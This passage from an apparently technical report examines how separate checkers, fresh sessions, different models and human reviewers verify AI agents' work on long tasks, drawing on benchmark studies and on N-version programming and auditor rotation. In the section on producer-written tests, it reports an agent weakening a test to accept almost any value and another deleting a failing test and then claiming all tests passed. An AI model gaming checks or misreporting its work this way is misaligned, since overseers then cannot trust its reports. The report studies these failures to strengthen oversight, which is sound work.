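The main argument against frequent resets is that a fresh checker doesn't know what has already been discussed. It may challenge the rounding on invoices again, even though the tax rule settled that question earlier. It may also miss an objection that the producer never resolved. A checker that stays in the conversation has a better chance of remembering both, although *From Static to Dynamic* found that models also lose track of partly fixed defects over several rounds of review.

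One answer is to separate finding new faults from keeping track of old ones. The fresh checker does the first job, and a record outside its session does the second:

1. When a checker raises a question, the harness records it with its place in the artifact and the evidence that would settle it.
2. At the next stage, a fresh checker reviews the artifact and records its findings without seeing the list.
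3. The harness compares the new findings with the list. If one matches a settled question, the checker receives the evidence that settled it and decides whether that evidence still applies.
4. A separate session looks for evidence on each open question.
5. The harness closes a question only when someone supplies the required evidence, and reopens it if the relevant part of the artifact changes.

At stage 2 of the billing job, the checker would write in the entry that it doesn't know whether "amount_usd" holds dollars or cents, and that it needs the old documentation or a matching invoice to find out. The producer's remark about yearly contracts is neither, so it wouldn't settle the question. Naming the evidence before the producer replies makes the checker less likely to accept a confident answer in its place.

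The harness has to raise these questions itself. When Salle and colleagues saved an agent's full history to a file before compaction, the agents did no better than with a summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

No trial of this division of work has turned up. The weakest point in the division is probably step 3, because matching findings requires judgment. The harness could wrongly match a new finding about high totals with an old question about customer growth, and the checker would then receive an answer to the wrong question. A trial could give the same job to a standing checker, to fresh checkers without a record, and to fresh checkers with one. It would need to count the planted defects each arrangement catches, the settled questions it reopens without new evidence, and the open questions it loses.

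## Checking claims against files, data and tests

It matters who finds the evidence that settles an open question. At stage 2 of the billing job, the producer offered the column name as evidence. A checker that finds an old invoice itself gets a figure the producer neither wrote nor chose, and the invoice shows $49.99 regardless of what the producer believes about the unit.

Checking a claim against a source file works even when the producer and the checker are the same model. Their shared training may lead both to read "amount_usd" as dollars, but it doesn't change the amount on the original invoice. The checker can still fail to think of the invoice or misread it, so the two aren't fully independent.

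*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why a model can detect its own errors. Several attempts at a task expose alternatives that no single attempt considered. A checker can concentrate on one claim instead of finishing the whole job. It can look up a source or recompute a figure that the attempts never examined. It can also follow written procedures based on past failures. The producer had the same tools but no particular reason to use them on the claim being checked.

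### Ten attempts and three contexts

VeriHarness, the system they built, works as follows:

1. The producer attempts the task ten times, and the harness saves each artifact with a log of the actions behind it.
2. A checker called the disagreement resolver looks for claims on which the attempts differ. It picks the check most likely to separate the competing values and drops any value that the evidence contradicts. If the evidence contradicts all of them, it records a new value only when the evidence establishes one.
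3. A second checker, the consensus challenger, works at the same time in a separate context. It takes claims that all the attempts share, considers how each could be wrong and tests those possibilities. It also looks for requirements that every attempt missed.
4. A third, fresh context receives the evidence from both checkers but not their conversations. It chooses the attempt with the fewest proven defects, plans corrections and lists the claims that remain unsettled.
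5. The same context makes the corrections and delivers the artifact.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a company's 2025 revenue from its final financial report. For simplicity, the example uses three attempts. Two cite a draft report and give 100 million, and the third cites the final report and gives 120 million. All three label the figure as US dollars. The resolver checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft, so the amount is 120 million. The challenger checks the source's metadata and finds that the currency is euros.

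A vote would have given the answer as 100 million dollars, and choosing the best attempt would have given 120 million dollars. None of the attempts contained the right answer, 120 million euros.

The checkers can open the attempts' action logs, so they can see the producer's account. Any gain in independence comes from the checks they run.

### How often agreement was wrong

To decide whether a claim is disputed, Zhang and colleagues use the entropy of the attempts' answers. If π(*v*) is the share of attempts that give the value *v*, then

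*H* = −Σ π(*v*) log π(*v*)

This is zero when all the attempts agree. In the revenue example, it is 0.64 for the amount (using natural logarithms) and zero for the currency.

One test compared 1,692 claims across ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of 434 banking, consulting and legal tasks. The attempts agreed on 917 claims, and the benchmark's grader judged 34% of the agreed values wrong. For 74% of the 775 disputed claims, at least one attempt gave the correct value, but the most frequent value was correct for only 47%.

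From these figures, voting would get about 57% of all the claims right, and always picking the correct answer when at least one attempt had it would get about 70%. No attempt had the right answer for the other 30%. If each attempt had been wrong on half of the claims, independently of the others, all ten would have been wrong on only 0.1%. About 18% of all the claims were wrong in the same way in all ten attempts, though some of these shared errors may be omissions, because the analysis counts a missing answer as a value.

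One model made the same mistake ten times. The attempts never exchanged messages, so this false consensus didn't come from agents giving in to each other.

### Which parts of the system helped

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriHarness on five benchmarks of professional work, including memos, spreadsheets and code changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each served as both producer and checker, without access to the reference answers or marking criteria. The table gives average scores across the benchmarks. Every row after the second includes corrections to the artifact.

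| Arrangement | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| One checker with the same tools but no protocol | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness with only the challenger | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| VeriHarness with only the resolver | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| VeriHarness without written checking procedures | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness with both investigations in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
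| Full VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The full system scored 6.2 points higher than a single attempt when both used Gemini, and 6.4 points higher when both used Claude, calculated before rounding. Gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 4.2 points on spreadsheets to 11.7 on the banking, consulting and legal tasks, both with Claude.

Access to evidence accounts for part of the gain. When VeriHarness had to return one of the ten attempts unchanged, it gained 4.4 points with Gemini and 4.1 with Claude. A checker with the same files and tools, but only a general instruction to score the attempts, gained about half as much, 2.2 and 2.0 points. The rest came from a protocol and written procedures that direct the checker to particular claims. A selector that knew the grades would have gained 15.5 and 13.5 points, so VeriHarness often failed to pick the best attempt.

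Running the two investigations in separate contexts added 0.8 points with each model. Zhang and colleagues separated them so that disputed claims wouldn't take attention away from agreed ones. No arrangement put a checker inside the producer's conversation, so the 0.8 points don't measure the effect of independence from the producer.

The written procedures contributed more, 2.1 points with Gemini and 2.3 with Claude. They are short instructions, such as to check that a growth rate covers the years in its label. In another experiment, Claude extended them using graded failures from practice tasks. On tasks it hadn't practised, this added 6.8 points on one benchmark and 3.7 on another. A team could extend its own procedures in the same way, using errors it finds after approval.

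### Shared errors that survived

With Claude on the banking, consulting and legal tasks, the challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right. But it also upheld errors that the attempts shared. In about 70% of those cases, it had tested a correct intermediate result, while the error was in a later step.

In the billing job, the error comes before the calculations. If the challenger recomputes an invoice total from the migrated charges, the total matches in all ten attempts because the addition is right, even though the charges are wrong. The recomputation does check the addition, but it starts from data the producer has already misread. To catch the error, the challenger would have to go back to a source that predates the producer's work, such as the original invoice. The procedures Claude developed from its failures include a similar warning against treating a recomputation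 that matches the attempts as confirmation.

### Checking while the producer works

VeriHarness starts checking only when all the attempts are finished. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also check claims during the work. The producer submits claims, and the checker tests them in the background. If a claim fails, the producer receives a counterexample with the checker's next reply. On two of the three benchmarks, if the producer tries to stop before the checker has certified its final claim, the system sends it back to work, up to three times per claim.

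Six model roles share the checking, and a fixed program computes the verdict from their evidence, so no model can award a pass directly. One role lists the conditions the finished work must meet. It receives only the task and basic information about the starting files, not the producer's account, answer or finished work, so the producer can't reduce the goal to something like passing the supplied tests. Other roles look for gaps in the conditions, propose checks, run them and review the results.

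Sun and colleagues ran the same agent with and without this checker, using GPT-5.6 Luna throughout. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Terminal-Bench tasks are done by typing commands, and CyberGym tasks involve finding inputs that crash vulnerable programs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the checker | Solved with the checker | Solved only with it | Solved only without it |
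|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public sample | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym, subset | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Each task ran once per arrangement. None of the three differences quite reaches the usual 5% significance threshold on its own. Across all three comparisons, the arrangement with the checker solved 30 tasks that the plain agent didn't, and the plain agent solved 9 that the other arrangement didn't. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. However, the checker made runs take about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues didn't give the plain agent an equal amount of extra computation.

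On one mathematics problem, the agent first reached the same wrong value in both arrangements. It differed from the correct value by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to reveal. The checker disproved the wrong value analytically, and the agent corrected it.

The system can also rank finished attempts. On 36 Terminal-Bench tasks with both passing and failing attempts, it ranked a passing attempt first or tied for first in 30. A checker that used the same model but only read and scored the transcripts did so in 24.

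Two of the six failures involved circular evidence, where the checker tested the result against the final state the producer had left. In another case, the task was to find the document fifth most similar to a query. The producer ranked the documents wrongly, and the checker accepted the recorded ranking as proof. When a stronger model replaced Luna as the checker, it judged the result only partially verified. But both models approved a database recovery after checking it against the producer's own repaired database. Opening a file gives a checker independent evidence only if the producer's mistake hasn't affected that file.

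### When corrections make the checker a co-author

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) require the checker to report defects without repairing them, so that it doesn't help design the artifact. The checker sends back the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement that the behaviour violates. It doesn't share its test code, so the producer can't tailor the work to those particular tests. In the billing job, the checker would report a stored value of 4999, an old invoice for $49.99 and a new one for $4,999.

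Counterexamples also seem to work better than a bare rejection. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, one round of feedback naming the failing tests helped two models about as much as three rounds saying only that verification had failed. Restarting an agent on the same faulty code without any message didn't help.

VeriHarness doesn't follow Sion and April's rule. Its third context plans the corrections, makes them and delivers the result without another investigation. The benchmark scores show that these corrections help on average, but any mistake in them is delivered unchecked.

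Even a checker that returns only counterexamples gives the producer several chances to get an error past it. Suppose the producer makes errors in 10% of stages, the checker catches 80% of them and never raises a false alarm, and half of the repairs work. Of the stages approved at the first submission, 2.2% are wrong. If the producer resubmits until every stage is approved, 3.3% are wrong, because each failed repair has another 20% chance of being approved. The loop is still well worth having, since 10% would be wrong without it. But approval after several rounds is weaker evidence than approval at the first attempt.

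The checker therefore becomes part of the production, though much less than one that writes the repairs. The gains Sun and colleagues measured are still meaningful because the benchmarks' own scoring decided which tasks counted as solved. A team without outside scoring could reserve a final set of checks for a fresh session and never use them for feedback.

### Tests written by the producer

A producer can write its own misunderstanding into its tests, as it did at stage 4 of the billing job. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable producer-written tests are in long sessions. Ten coding agents developed 73 software features in two to ten stages each, with the same conversation and code throughout. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.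 Passing self-tests therefore multiplied the odds that a stage was correct by only about 1.1. Right after a failed stage, 24.5% of stages with passing self-tests were correct.

Even when the agents' checks covered all the acceptance criteria, only 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests. A test can exercise the right behaviour but expect the wrong result, as a billing test would if it expected $4,999. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes agents that tried out their own automatic checkers only on solutions the checkers already accepted, so the agents never noticed that the checkers rejected other valid solutions.

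A separate checker can make the same mistake if it writes tests while looking at the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for faulty methods from real Java projects. One method wrongly treated the text "abc" as different when it was stored in another type of object, and a model wrote a test that required this behaviour. Models wrote more tests that found bugs when they were given a description of what the method was meant to do instead of its code. Giving them both the description and the code didn't meaningfully reduce the problem.

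A producer that controls its tests can weaken them. An agent in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) replaced a test that required the value 5 with one that accepted almost any value. In another case, it deleted a failing test, then reported that all the remaining tests passed.

Tests from a fresh session can catch more faults than the producer's own tests. In the experiment by Sion and April, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, and its own tests caught 85.1% of 46 planted faults. Tests from a new session of the same model caught 95.4%. The new session first wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code. The producer's code had no errors apart from the planted faults, so the gap shows that the producer tested too little, not that the fresh session would have avoided a shared misreading like the one about dollars.

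### Claims that evidence can't settle

Some claims have no outside evidence to check them against. The company may have lost the old system's documentation and every old invoice, or the request may not specify how to round tax. Other claims are matters of judgement, such as whether a report has the right emphasis. A checker can't settle either kind by working harder, so it should mark them as unresolved instead of approving them. VeriHarness keeps a list of unresolved claims and, where the format allows, delivers both readings. If there is no evidence about the unit in the billing job, someone has to ask the company.

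A checker may also be unable to access evidence that exists. In two of Agent-as-a-Verifier's six ranking failures, the decisive checks couldn't run in its restricted environment. In one case, the checker needed to run an image-processing model.

The tools that run the checks can also be wrong. Sion and April's harness ran some of the checker's tests without the inputs they needed, so 282 tests failed on every program, including the correct reference version. A producer exposed the fault by pointing out the missing inputs. Partly because of this fault, blocking every program that failed a test would have stopped correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. With the tests repaired, it would still have done so in 8.

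### What the checks cost

In VeriHarness, choosing among finished attempts costs $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and correcting the chosen attempt costs about three times as much as choosing it. These figures exclude the cost of producing the attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 per ten attempts. Ten complete attempts may be impractical for a task that takes days, but a harness could repeat a single important stage.

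Agent-as-a-Verifier needs only one attempt, but it took tens of minutes to certify a finished Terminal-Bench attempt that had taken about three minutes to produce. At that rate, few teams could check every claim in a long task. The claims most worth checking are those that later work depends on, and the best time to check them is before that work begins. In *BOBA*, requests built on a repaired mistake failed no more often than requests built on correct code, while an unrepaired mistake roughly doubled the failure rate of the next request. For the billing job, that means comparing one charge with one old invoice at stage 2, before the other eight stages rely on it.

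## Using other models or rotating the checker

A fresh session of the same model has the same training as the producer, so at stage 2 of the billing job it may also interpret "amount_usd" as dollars. A model with different training might flag the column name as doubtful. The benefit of switching depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

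Engineers faced the same question about human programmers in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate people or teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Two versions can also check each other. On the Airbus A310, the system that controlled the wing flaps disconnected if its two programs' outputs differed too much. Both uses assume that separately written programs fail independently, so two are seldom wrong on the same input.

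In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

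The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and failures are independent, the chance that more than one version fails on an input is

*P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

where *P*₀ is the chance that none fails, found by multiplying all the (1 − *p*ᵢ) together, and *P*₁ is the chance that exactly one does. For these programs, that gives about 126 shared failures in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, which is 100.5 standard deviations above the expected number, so the researchers rejected the assumption of independence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

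The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. Others handled only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, because the specification was clear on both points. Similarly, two people could separately read "amount_usd" as dollars.

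Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. More than one program failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is smaller than it was for the students, but this doesn't show that the agents were more diverse, because one very poor program accounts for about three quarters of the expected overlap.

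Changing the tool made only a modest difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different tools and 65% of pairs from the same tool. Many programs made the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, the very poor program contributed 218 of the 387. Voting is good at removing the errors of a single bad version, but it can't remove an error that most versions share.

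### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

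In the first dataset, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. In the second, sharing a company raised this rate by seven points, and sharing an architecture raised it by another eight. In both datasets, more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

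*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, so the trend isn't due to a company training one of its models on the output of another.

More recent models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At these rates, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, instead of the 8% expected under independence. The researchers express the loss as an effective number of judges:

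effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If a producer's and checker's errors overlapped this much, a checker with a nominal recall of 92% would have an effective recall of about 40%. The true overlap may be smaller, because a mistake in the reference answers makes every good judge look wrong at once.

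A checker that makes different mistakes from the producer is of little use if it also makes many more. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while three leading models from different companies scored 93.3% without them.

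Voting can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often didn't select it. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a contrary result. It scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The scores of the two best models, from the Claude and Gemini families, correlated at only 0.12, while those of the weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average. However, this correlation doesn't measure how often models choose the same wrong answer, and the low figure comes from a single pair. On balance, stronger models do seem to share more of their errors, so two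 leading models from different companies are less independent than they look.

### What a different model catches in review

A checker may behave differently from a model answering test questions, because it has the work in front of it. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by the producer's own model together found 42.7% of the 150 planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But on the 29 artifacts where all the reviews worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a gap that could easily be chance. The mixed pair may therefore have found more errors than the producer's own model simply because GPT-5.4 was a better checker.

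The models did have different strengths. When both saw only the artifact, the producer's model had an F1 of 40.7% on code and GPT-5.4 had 29.8%. On technical documents, GPT-5.4 had 40.7% and the producer's model had 24.5%. Song didn't test whether chance could explain these gaps. Changing models also introduced a new kind of false alarm: the outside models sometimes flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent, apparently because it was missing from their training. Based on a keyword count, these errors made up about 9% of the outside models' false alarms.

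In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models check each other's programs on 116 programming problems. After one model wrote a program, a checker read the problem and the program, then returned a final version without running any code. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Producer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
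| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs by 18 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 gained 13 points by reviewing its own work, so most of the improvement didn't require a different model. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. Even the best mixed pair solved slightly fewer problems than Claude did alone, at nearly twice the cost ($0.44 per problem versus $0.23). These checkers rewrote the code, and one that only reported defects would be less likely to break a working program.

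A new checker may also differ only in its threshold for accepting work. In *BOBA*, ten current models reviewed one another's code and their own. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones. No model could tell a right implementation from a wrong one for the same request in more than 19% of cases. A team that replaced a Claude checker with a GPT one would see many more objections and could mistake this strictness for independence.

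### A pilot of review across providers

A checker from another provider needs extra software to pass work back and forth, and that software can fail without anyone noticing. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which Codex and Claude review each other's finished answers. The review is advisory. It arrives after the developer has the answer, and the checker has no permission to change files.

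Their pilot covered 20 turns, each with one instruction, the producer's answer and a review. An agent wrote the tasks, which were all read-only analysis of a real codebase, such as finding bugs or gaps in its tests. Codex was the producer in ten turns and Claude in the other ten.

A fresh session of Claude Opus 5 then judged whether each review contained a finding that mattered, such as one that would correct a false technical claim. It saw the turns in shuffled order without the models' names, and had to check factual claims against the source code. It judged that eight of the 20 reviews (40%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 64%) contained such a finding, including two of the ten by Claude and six of the ten by Codex. The pilot can't rank the two checkers, because they reviewed work on different tasks and the judge came from the same family as one of the models in every turn. No person audited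 the judgments.

Xu and Chen also found three faults that made a failed review look complete:

- The checker received only part of the answer but returned a clean verdict. In tests, the system had accepted this even when just 1% of the text arrived.
- Someone cancelled the review while the system was closing the checker's process, but the system still recorded it as complete.
- The checker's process ended with an error after it had printed a well-formed verdict, and the system accepted the verdict.

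They repaired all three faults. They found the last one when a larger study had already collected 25 turns and had two more pending. The system hadn't recorded how each process ended, so they couldn't tell which reviews the fault had affected. They set all 27 turns aside and started over. By 7 October 2026, they had eight valid turns.

These faults are serious for a team that counts approvals, because a review that did not run properly can look like one that found no problems. A harness should confirm that the checker received the whole artifact and finished normally before it records any verdict.

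Xu and Chen don't claim that the system is reliable in the field, that review improved the final code, that 40% of reviews in ordinary use would find something important, or that a team could safely have skipped the 12 reviews that found nothing important. Xu develops the system and may benefit if others adopt it.

### Term limits for auditors

US and EU laws limit how long financial auditors can check the same client. After years with one company, an auditor may trust its managers too readily and rely on last year's conclusions, and the audit firm may not want to lose the fees. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore bars the lead partner on a listed company's audit, and the partner who reviews that audit, from serving more than five years in a row, but it lets the firm stay. EU Regulation 537/2014 makes listed companies, banks and insurers change the firm itself, normally after ten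 years. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

Replacing the audit partner is like starting a fresh session of the same model, because the firm's training and methods stay the same. Replacing the firm is closer to changing the model.

The evidence on audit quality is mixed. Carey and Simnett (2006) studied Australian companies and found that partners who had long audited a troubled client were less likely to warn that it might not survive. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The departing partner may take more care because someone else will soon see the work.

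But Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting in the US was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure, and no more likely in long relationships. New auditors know less about the client's business, so they may miss things and depend more on managers' explanations. However, most of these changes of auditor were not compulsory, and companies that change auditors by choice may already be in trouble. The EU rules try to limit the loss of knowledge by giving the new firm access to some of the old firm's reports, which serve as a handover package.

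The comparison with AI partly fails because an auditor can't forget a client on request. Regulators have to replace the auditor to remove the familiarity, and much of the useful knowledge is lost too. A harness can reset a model and keep the task's documents in files. The model also has no fees to protect, and its training doesn't become more like the producer's as the task goes on. There is therefore little reason to limit how long the same model serves as checker, though it makes sense to limit the length of each session.

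Rotating models between stages also helps less than it seems to. Alternating the two models in Song's experiment would have caught about 40% of the errors, the average of their separate catch rates, because only one model would have reviewed each artifact. Having both models review everything caught 56.7% but required twice as many reviews. In the billing job, a new model at stage 6 can help with the error from stage 2 only if the harness sends it back to that code.

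### Fresh session, different model or human checker

People appear to share fewer errors with models than models share with each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range compares people with other people, so it doesn't directly measure how much a person's errors overlap with a model's.

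Code review gives more direct evidence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI checkers on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, and on an equal number that were found only afterwards. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs the reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. AI checkers did worse on a company's large internal codebases, partly because finding the bugs there required deeper knowledge of the business. In the billing job, for example, someone in accounts might remember that the old system counts in cents.

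| Checker | Shared training | Shared context and conclusions | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session of the same model | Remains | Removed, unless the handover restores them | Reading the work again, and the handover loss |
| Fresh session of a different model | Partly removed, probably least between two leading models | Removed, unless the handover restores them | The same, plus a second provider, new false alarms and more software that can fail |
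| Person with the artifact and sources | Largely removed, though people and models can misread the same name | Removed if the person reaches a verdict before reading the summaries and approvals | Staff time and delay |

In Xiang and colleagues' test, a review added $0.12 to $0.25 to the cost of each problem, whether or not it used a different model. Human time usually costs far more, but a person can help without finding the cause of a fault. In *BOBA*, agents worked through chains of 20 requests. Telling them only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the work, raised the share of chains they completed from 51% to 59%. Hidden tests detected those failures, and a person trying out the software would notice fewer of them.

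These costs suggest using fresh sessions routinely, adding a second model at stages that much of the later work depends on, and saving people for questions the models can't settle. Nobody has compared the three on the same long task. UT Austin's slides recommend a fixed limit on the number of review rounds. Reaching the limit doesn't count as approval, and if a serious objection remains, a person receives the exact disagreement. At stage 2 of the billing job, that person would only need to answer whether "amount_usd" holds dollars or cents.
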